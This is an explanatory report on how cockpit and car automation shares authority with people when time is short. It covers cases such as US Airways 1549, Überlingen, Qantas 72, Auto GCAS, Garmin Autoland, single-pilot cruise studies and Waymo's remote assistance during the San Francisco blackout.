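The first officer had 37 hours on the A320, far fewer than either Air France co-pilot had on the A330. But he had qualified on it just two weeks earlier, and he said the training helped him find the right checklist at once.

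Good judgement here included departing from the written procedure. Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much more time. The pilots had time for only about a third of it. They never reached the instruction to start the auxiliary power unit, but the captain had already started it, which kept the electricity on and preserved the software's protection against a stall.

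The crew also lacked information that a machine might have given them. The engine computers could not show how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, though no pilot could have. The NTSB recommended developing sensors that could show crews the extent of such damage.

The captain believed he had held the best gliding speed, but the aircraft flew more slowly than that for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. This made it harder to soften the landing, and the impact damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the error partly to stress and workload, which narrow a person's attention. The low-speed alarm did not sound because warnings about the ground took priority over it.

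The US Airways pilots faced a far worse failure than the Air France pilots, but they understood it almost immediately because they had seen the birds in daylight and heard the engines run down. The Air France pilots had a minor fault that they could not make sense of, at night and in cloud. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that one crew was simply better than the other. Time pressure did the most harm when the crew did not know what problem they had.

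### Could the aircraft have returned to LaGuardia?

Investigators asked pilots to repeat the flight in an Airbus engineering simulator from just before the bird strike, and to turn towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Runway | Attempts with an immediate turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
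| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

When these results came out, CBS News (2010) ran the headline "Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", using the captain's nickname. The article explained that the river had been the better choice, but the headline shows how the case looks in hindsight.

The simulator pilots knew beforehand that both engines would fail and not recover, whereas the real crew had to find this out. In one further run, the investigators added a 35-second delay to allow time for recognising the loss of thrust and deciding what to do. The pilot tried to reach runway 13, which had given the best results, and failed.

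Thirty-five seconds was a short allowance. At that point in the real flight, the first officer had not yet read out the first line of the checklist. More than a minute after the strike, the captain still thought the left engine was recovering a little. A single run cannot show how likely a delayed return was to succeed, but a separate computer analysis supports the same conclusion. It found that the aircraft could have reached LaGuardia only if it had begun its approach within about 16 seconds of the strike, four seconds after the captain took control.

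Judging the decision in hindsight can also mean overlooking the danger of a failed turn. Even with an immediate turn, seven of the 15 attempts failed. In a real flight, a failed attempt could have ended in a crash in a crowded part of the city, and the captain said turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". The river was always within reach, and rescue boats were close by.

Landing on the river was also risky. The aircraft's approval for landing on water assumed a very shallow descent at touchdown. In 12 usable simulator attempts, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique, came close to achieving this. The captain therefore had to choose between a runway he probably could not reach and a water landing that was likely to damage the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that, given what he knew at the time, the river gave those on board the best chance of survival.

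### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

Air France 447 carried three pilots because the flight was long. Airlines add pilots on long routes so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which a long flight would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the manufacturers' case for letting one pilot rest during the cruise. Aircraft already fly the cruise almost entirely on autopilot, and the pilot left at the controls would keep it on at all times. The other pilot would leave to rest only if the aircraft had no serious faults and the crew foresaw no difficult weather or airspace. If anything complicated came up, the pilot at the controls would wake the other.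 New equipment would monitor the pilot at the controls for signs of illness or sleep and keep the aircraft on a safe path until the other pilot arrived. It would also fly some emergency manoeuvres, such as a descent after a loss of cabin pressure.

The manufacturers can also point out that pilots already sometimes fly alone. European guidance lets one of two pilots take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in cruise, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The eMCO rest would last two to two and a half hours, giving pilots a better chance of proper sleep.

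Airlines would save money if they needed fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to extend the hours that two pilots may fly. Without that change, the researchers expected no such savings, and airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom. The other used an A350 simulator to see how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and with failures. The centres compared each situation with today's flights, in which two pilots are normally at the controls.

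### Waking the resting pilot

People who have just woken up think less clearly for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues concluded from earlier research that it can last up to 35 minutes, though it fades fastest at the start. They advised that a pilot who has just woken up should not fly or take part in decisions until the effect has passed.

Few pilots would follow that advice in an emergency. Most participants in the A350 trials found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several called it artificial. They thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to wake up to a serious problem and stay out of it. Letting pilots judge their own readiness is a poor alternative, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how alert they are.

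The A320 trials found no measurable effect of sleep inertia on crew performance. Crews who had to cut a rest short dealt with an engine fire as well as crews who had not been resting. But the fire started only after the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit, so the test left out the most difficult period. Crews also said it was hard to start working as a team again, partly because the returning pilot had been out of the loop for so long.

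The captain of Air France 447 had the same difficulty. He returned to the cockpit within 97 seconds, far sooner than an eMCO procedure would require, but still could not work out what had happened, even though two colleagues were there to brief him. A lone pilot would have to explain the failure while also handling it and flying the aircraft.

Some emergencies happen too fast for a sleeping pilot to wake up and respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time. An automatic descent would protect the aircraft, but it would not guarantee that either pilot was fit to fly afterwards.

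### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

A second pilot can notice that a colleague has collapsed, is sweating, or is giving odd answers. In a 1971 experiment, pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues used that average as the standard for any replacement for the second pilot, and found no equipment that could meet it for every kind of incapacity.

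Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light may make them unreliable, and drowsiness is only one of the many problems a pilot might have. Heart and brain sensors might detect more of them, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot in cruise may do nothing for long periods. The system could ask the pilot to press a button from time to time, as some trains do, but this could cause false alarms and interrupt the pilot.

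Airlines could instead send cabin crew to check on the pilot. If someone looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go undiscovered for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the 1971 experiment. A short visit might also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flights with only one pilot on board, cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots on charter and similar flights became incapacitated 32 times, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

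These figures show how much a second pilot can matter, but they overstate the risk of eMCO. The charter aircraft were mostly smaller and had much less automation, and under eMCO a second pilot would be on board, though asleep. The danger would depend on how quickly that pilot could take over, or on whether the aircraft could land by itself.

Fatigue is probably a more common problem than sudden illness. In the companion survey, pilots reported seeing signs of subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This figure relies on pilots' memories, and it probably includes tiredness because the survey did not define the term. In the A320 trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also said they were bored throughout. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to talk to, and a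 colleague is the person most likely to notice a pilot nodding off.

Even a healthy pilot may need to leave the seat to use the toilet. Rutten and colleagues put the average interval between toilet breaks at a little over two hours, about the length of the shorter eMCO rest. Two-pilot crews manage this easily. A lone pilot who could not wait would have to leave the aircraft unattended or hand it over to someone who had just woken up.

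### Replacing the cross-check

A second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes. In the A350 trials, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The pilots found the error only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Almost everyone in the trials worried about having nobody to check their work.

Software can check some predictable steps, such as whether a pilot has selected the right switch, but it cannot yet check every decision, especially those that require weighing the weather, the fuel and a sick passenger. Pilots can check their own decisions, but someone who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for having a second pilot check such decisions.

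Having two pilots does not guarantee an effective cross-check. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb but did not keep watching the flight path to make sure his colleague corrected it. A future system could therefore match today's standard without catching every mistake, but it would have to catch roughly as many as real crews do. Nobody has shown how to measure that for decisions as varied as those in an emergency.

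Lone pilots who woke their colleague as soon as the medical problem began to develop had a lower workload than those who waited. This supports the manufacturers' idea of cutting a rest short at the first sign of difficulty, but the idea relies on the lone pilot recognising that sign. Frequent interruptions would also reduce the sleep that the arrangement is meant to provide.

### The 2025 conclusion and what followed

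Rutten and colleagues concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, but they did not show that it was more dangerous. The manufacturers were asking to change an established safety standard, so it was up to them to provide evidence that eMCO was as safe.

The evidence on both sides is limited. The A320 trials had few participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of sleep inertia. The 35-minute and 90-second figures came from older research, and the 90-second figure came from a single experiment more than 50 years ago. Most importantly, the manufacturers did not disclose the details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could judge the proposal only against existing technology and general descriptions of what might replace it. A manufacturer with a much better cockpit could fairly object that the researchers had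 not tested it.

EASA accepted the conclusion but said it applied to current cockpit designs. The agency decided to focus its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would need to change first.

The agency has in mind a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and health, and protects against security threats. It will consider smaller crews only after such systems have proved beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. Using them with two pilots first lets airlines compare a monitoring system's alerts with what the second pilot notices, while that pilot can still take over. Airlines could collect many cases of drowsiness this way, but sudden collapse is so rare that they would also need simulations to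 test how well the system detects it.

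## What the machine does when nobody responds in time

A driver who has fallen asleep may never answer a takeover request, and some hazards arrive too fast for even an alert person to handle. In both cases the machine has to act alone. A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft has to climb, descend or land, so aircraft designers have built several different last-resort systems.

### How a Level 3 car stops itself

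Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car normally begins its minimum risk manoeuvre once a takeover request has gone unanswered for at least ten seconds. The regulation sets a target of braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can reach in an emergency. At that rate, a car stops from 60 km/h in about 4 seconds and 35 metres, and from 130 km/h in about 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car may brake harder for a moment to jolt the driver into responding, or after a severe failure.

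The hazard lights come on as the manoeuvre starts. The car must head for the least risky stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder. If it has to change lanes, it normally waits at least three seconds first. It switches from the hazard lights to the indicator while it moves across. It may accept smaller margins than in an ordinary lane change. For example, it may make an approaching driver brake at 3.7 metres per second squared instead of 3.0. When it moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, it may also leave a gap of half a second instead of a full second.

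The driver can take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, leaves the hazard lights on and cannot drive away. The driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane, which is most dangerous where traffic is moving fast. A driver coming up behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, and then brakes hard, needs about 123 metres to stop. A car that has stopped just past a bend may not be visible from that far away. An approaching car may also fail to brake at all. In the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, a car with driver assistance ran into stationary vehicles at night without braking.

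This is why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes while stopping. But the car may have no shoulder to move to, as in many tunnels and on many bridges, or the fault that made it stop may have disabled the sensors it needs to check the next lane. If the driver has collapsed, the car stays where it stopped until someone moves it.

It may be hard to find out how often cars stop in unsafe places. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE International's April 2026 objection to the draft of the UN's broader rules on automated driving. The draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle that failed to reach a stable stop, but not one that stopped in an unsafe place.

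### The cut-in formula

When another vehicle cuts in, the car has no time to ask for help. Regulation 157 specifies which of these collisions a Level 3 car must avoid. It must do so whenever

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The closing speed is how much faster the car is travelling than the vehicle cutting in. The regulation measures the time to collision when that vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The requirement applies if the vehicle cutting in holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

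The formula follows from the distance needed to brake. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes one sixth of a second to lose each metre per second of closing speed. Meanwhile, its average closing speed is half the original, so the gap shrinks by the original closing speed squared ÷ 12. Dividing that distance by the original closing speed gives the first term as a time. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect.

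| Closing speed | Threshold | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40 m |

The second row would apply to a car at 130 km/h when a lorry pulls out at 94 km/h. The driver would have less than 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, whereas the average takeover in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined took 2.72 seconds. Even a driver who was watching would struggle. In the regulation's model, an attentive driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, although some of that time passes before the lorry reaches the line.

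Below the threshold, a collision may be unavoidable, but the regulation still requires the car to try to reduce the harm and forbids it from handing over control or switching itself off. The car is also allowed to delay a driver's attempt to switch the system off until the danger has passed, and to weaken or ignore the driver's steering or braking if it would cause a collision. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which says the driver can override the system at any time.

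### Automatic emergency braking

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, including those without any driving automation. The evidence that it works is much better than the evidence for driver monitoring. PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US government, matched manufacturers' equipment records with police crash reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes.

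PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. PARTS's later *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found a reduction of nearly 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries for the newest group. Vehicles with pedestrian detection had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others on the road.

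Deciding when to brake is harder for the car at high speed. Swerving two metres to one side takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, if the car accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, but the time needed for braking grows with speed. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 36 km/h can wait until 0.6 seconds before impact to brake hard. By then it is too late to swerve, so the car is unlikely to interrupt a driver who has the situation under control. At 100 km/h it has to brake 1.7 seconds before impact, when the driver could still steer round the obstacle and may be about to do so. Some of its interventions will therefore be unnecessary.

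Some automatic braking has no apparent cause. NHTSA has been investigating 2019 to 2022 Honda Insights and Passports whose owners say the car braked hard with nothing in its path. When the agency moved to a more detailed stage of investigation, it had 475 reports, including three crashes that injured eight people. A driver following closely has little time to react to such braking.

An American rule issued in 2024 is meant to limit both kinds of error, failing to brake and braking needlessly. Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake automatically at up to 90 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives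 over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Two track tests can catch common mistakes, but they cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly over years of driving.

Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline to 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and asks for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary. The car makers' trade association had challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

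### How an aircraft computes a resolution advisory

An airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time until the two aircraft are closest, much as a car calculates time to collision. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that TCAS bases its warnings on time instead of distance, and gives them earlier at higher altitudes. Two aircraft that converge very slowly could get close before this time became short, so the system also has a minimum distance.

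If the vertical gap is also going to be too small, the crew first hears a traffic advisory, which tells them to look for the other aircraft and get ready. The resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. To choose it, the computer works out what would happen if the aircraft climbed or descended, and picks the direction that gives enough separation, usually with the smallest change to the flight path. The two aircraft exchange their choices by radio so that one goes up and the other down. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number switches.

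The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerating the aircraft up or down at a quarter of normal gravity. For a stronger or reversed instruction later in the encounter, the assumed limit is 2.5 seconds. If a crew in level flight gets 25 seconds' warning and an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, a pilot who responds in five seconds will have climbed about 460 feet by the closest approach, and one who takes ten seconds about 335 feet.

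EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) acknowledges that the system sometimes gives unnecessary alerts. A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, so pilots can follow an alert first and judge afterwards whether it was necessary.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people on board the Tupolev and two on the Boeing. A single Swiss controller was handling the area while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late.

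| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction |
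| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev had already begun to descend when its crew heard the TCAS instruction to climb. One pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Learmount, who reported on the investigation for FlightGlobal, notes that the controller's second instruction to descend may have confirmed the crew's decision. The controller did not know about the TCAS instruction to climb, and he did not respond to the Boeing crew's report.

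The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS at once. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which reproduces part of the official account, they increased their descent rate to about 2,600 feet a minute. About two seconds before the collision, they pushed the control column fully forward. By then both crews were trying to avoid each other by sight.

BFU's accident report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), blamed air traffic control for noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev crew for descending against the advisory. It also found that the TCAS rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, only the Boeing crew escaped criticism.

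The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew descended on the controller's instruction while the Boeing's crew descended on an automated advisory. Either plan might have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed below it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, the advisories would have separated the two aircraft.

International rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into the ground. ICAO (2022), the UN's aviation agency, reminded states in a letter that pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

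Engineers also prepared for pilots who disobey an advisory. The FAA's booklet on TCAS version 7.1 describes better logic for reversing an advisory when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, as these two were. Version 7.1 also uses the instruction "Level off" in place of a confusing one to adjust vertical speed. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists this version among the systems that European rules now require.

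### Waiting until the last moment to save a fighter

The pilot still flies the manoeuvre after most resolution advisories, but a fighter pilot heading for the ground may be unconscious. Tight turns can drain blood from the brain, and pilots also lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

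The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the computer rolled the wings level and pulled up hard at that moment. The system takes control only when that path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground. It then makes the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

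Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that stepped in early would get in their way, and they would turn it off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says Auto GCAS must be designed to act only when it has to. The pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes, but it works without any action from the pilot.

In its first rescue, soon after the Air Force began installing it in September 2014, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing dive. Its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had acted at "the very last possible second". In a later case, a foreign trainee with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a turn. AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* says that the aircraft dived for about 20 seconds before the system pulled up at 8,760 feet. It was then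 travelling at 652 knots with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, so it was losing about 275 metres of height per second. The trainee later met the test team, according to Edwards AFB.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One pilot was unconscious in a steep dive and would almost certainly have hit the ground without the system. The laboratory, as the system's developer, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Neither count includes how often the system has pulled up needlessly.

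### Landing without a pilot

Pulling up saves an aircraft for the moment, but someone or something still has to land it. Airliners have landed automatically for decades, but the crew choose the runway and set up the approach. Garmin's Autoland, made for smaller aircraft, does all of this without a pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when it detects an emergency. It picks an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces its plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

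Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots on board suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that this happened at 23,000 feet and that the system activated itself. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, adds that it flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need a pressurised cabin.

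Early accounts, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said that the pilot had been unable to fly, as the aircraft's own radio message had announced. The operator later explained that both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on and watch it because conditions were difficult.

The event showed that Autoland could choose an airport and land in a real emergency, but two people were ready to intervene if it made a mistake. A single success gives almost no indication of how often Autoland would fail. The message about the pilot was wrong, but fairly harmless because it led controllers to clear the way.

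### Qantas 72

The pilots of the King Air could have switched the system off, but the captain of Qantas flight 72 could not immediately overrule the computers when the A330 pitched down on false data. The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008, with 315 people on board, when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of false readings, some of which suggested that a stall was close.

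Airbus had planned for false readings. The flight computers compared the three units' readings, and if one jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good values for 1.2 seconds. But if the faulty unit sent another false reading just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it. They did so twice in under three minutes. The first time, the nose dropped to about 8 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The movement threw people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to a nearby airfield.

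On Qantas 72, better checking of the data was a more effective remedy than letting the captain override the computer would have been, and Airbus redesigned that part of the software. Each false command lasted less than two seconds, and a pilot with full authority would still have needed part of that time to notice and react. An override would have mattered more if the false commands had continued, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

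Withdrawing the protection whenever data look doubtful is also risky, because the crew may then stall the aircraft themselves, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

### When the machine should have the last word

The argument for letting machines make the final decision when time is shortest is that people take time to react, and no training can reduce that time to zero. The systems in this section apply this idea to different degrees.

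| System | Usual time available | Who acts | Can the person overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car in a cut-in | 1–2 s | Car | Usually, but the car may block an input that would cause a collision |
| Airbus stall protection | A few seconds | Aircraft | Not with the sidestick in the normal mode |
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds | Aircraft | Yes |
| Resolution advisory | 15–35 s | Usually the pilot | Yes, but the rules allow it only for safety |
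| Autoland | Minutes | Aircraft | Yes |

Speed alone does not settle the matter, because a machine can also make a mistake faster than anyone can correct it. Whether it should act depends on how likely the danger is to be real and on the harm that each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm that acting in time would prevent, and F the harm that acting needlessly would cause. Acting does more good than harm if

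p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a crash is 100 times as bad as needless braking, a car should brake when it is only about 1% sure of the danger. But at that level of certainty, 99 out of 100 interventions would be needless, and many drivers would switch the system off. The harm from false alarms therefore includes the protection those drivers lose in later emergencies.

Waiting for better data makes sense whenever the delay adds little risk. Qantas 72 was more than 11 kilometres up, so the computers could have taken another second or two to check the readings with little added risk, even if the wing had been close to a stall. The F-16 in a steep dive had no time to spare by the end, but Auto GCAS had already waited through the earlier part of the dive, and by then there was little doubt that the danger was real.

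Giving the machine authority is easiest to defend when a person cannot respond in time, several independent sensors agree, and the action is brief and does limited harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Emergency braking in a car meets the first condition almost by definition, but at night it often fails to meet the condition that several sensors agree. When two vehicles have to coordinate, as at Überlingen, it also matters that everyone follows the same authority.

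A human override is more useful when the machine depends on a single doubtful source, when its action lasts long enough for someone to correct it, or when the person knows something the machine cannot detect. The King Air's pilots had several minutes and could see that Autoland was flying a sensible approach. If Autoland had headed for a closed runway, they could have taken over.

A startled person may also override the machine by reflex. Regulation 157 therefore requires a driver's steering to exceed a certain force and duration before it overrides the car. The threshold has to be lower when the driver seems attentive, so that a driver who is watching the road can take control more easily than one who wakes up and grabs the wheel.

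## Supervising driverless vehicles from a distance

A driverless taxi that has stopped itself may have nobody on board who can drive it away, so companies that run these vehicles employ remote staff to help when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot resolve a problem. These staff usually have more time than a fallback user, because the car has stopped or slowed down. But they know less about the situation, and may be helping another car a minute later.

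### Monitoring, assistance and driving

| Type of remote work | What the person does | Who performs the driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the vehicle's status or camera images | ADS |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates over a data link | Remote driver |

In remote assistance, a person can suggest a path, but the ADS decides how to follow the suggestion and can reject it. This distinguishes remote assistance from steering, though the two can look similar. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely.

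Remote monitoring has the weakness Bainbridge described, since people cannot watch an uneventful screen for long. Waymo's remote agents avoid this by waiting for requests instead of watching particular cars, but this means they don't know the current situation when a request arrives.

### One request from question to answer

Motional, a robotaxi company, gave Markey the example of a vehicle that reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends its remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Information takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the agent, but if every agent is busy, the vehicle may have to wait far longer.

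The agent sees the scene through the vehicle's outside cameras, so a lorry that blocks the cameras also blocks the agent's view. The agent also joins partway through the trip and may not know about something that a person in the car might have seen, such as a police officer waving the traffic back a minute earlier.

The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The answer takes about 0.08 seconds to return. A pedestrian may have stepped out in the meantime, so the ADS checks the path again and does not move if something is in the way. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, Motional can send someone to the vehicle.

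The car's final check works better for obstacles than for misread scenes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation.

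### How far the car travels before the answer arrives

Waymo reports a typical one-way network delay of 0.25 seconds for its overseas staff, and says a whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If a staff member needs five seconds to look and respond, the network delay in both directions brings the total to 5.5 seconds.

| Speed | Distance during network delay (0.5 s) | Distance during whole exchange (5.5 s) |
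|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 15 m |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 61 m |
| 105 km/h | 15 m | 160 m |

Waiting for remote advice only delays a car that has already stopped. A car travelling at 40 km/h could brake to a halt in about 8 metres, long before the advice arrived. If another vehicle cut in one or two seconds ahead, the advice would come after the crash. Waymo accordingly says that its requests for advice are not meant for avoiding collisions.

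The agent spends most of the 5.5 seconds thinking. Waymo's American staff have a one-way delay of 0.15 seconds, so using them instead would save only 0.2 seconds per exchange. Network delay matters much more in remote driving, because it affects every correction the driver makes. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 9 metres in that time at 65 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, the top speed Tesla allows its remote drivers.

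### Why one cause can overwhelm the staff

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles need help and for how long:

Agents busy on average = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Waymo does not disclose how often its vehicles request help. If each of 3,000 vehicles needed help once an hour for 30 seconds, 25 agents would be busy on average. As long as the requests were independent of one another, the number of busy agents would usually stay within about ten of that average, and the company would almost never need all 70 agents.

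In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. Suppose 800 cars are driving among dark traffic lights, each car sends a request after every four minutes of driving, and 45 available agents can each answer two requests a minute. The cars would at first send 200 requests a minute, but the agents could answer only 90. The queue would grow until enough cars were stuck that the rest sent only 90 requests a minute. By then, 360 cars would be driving and 440 would be standing still, each for about five minutes per request.

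Doubling the number of free agents or halving the number of requests would cut the wait to less than a minute. Changing the software is probably cheaper than keeping dozens of extra people on duty for a rare event, but it helps only with causes the company has foreseen.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

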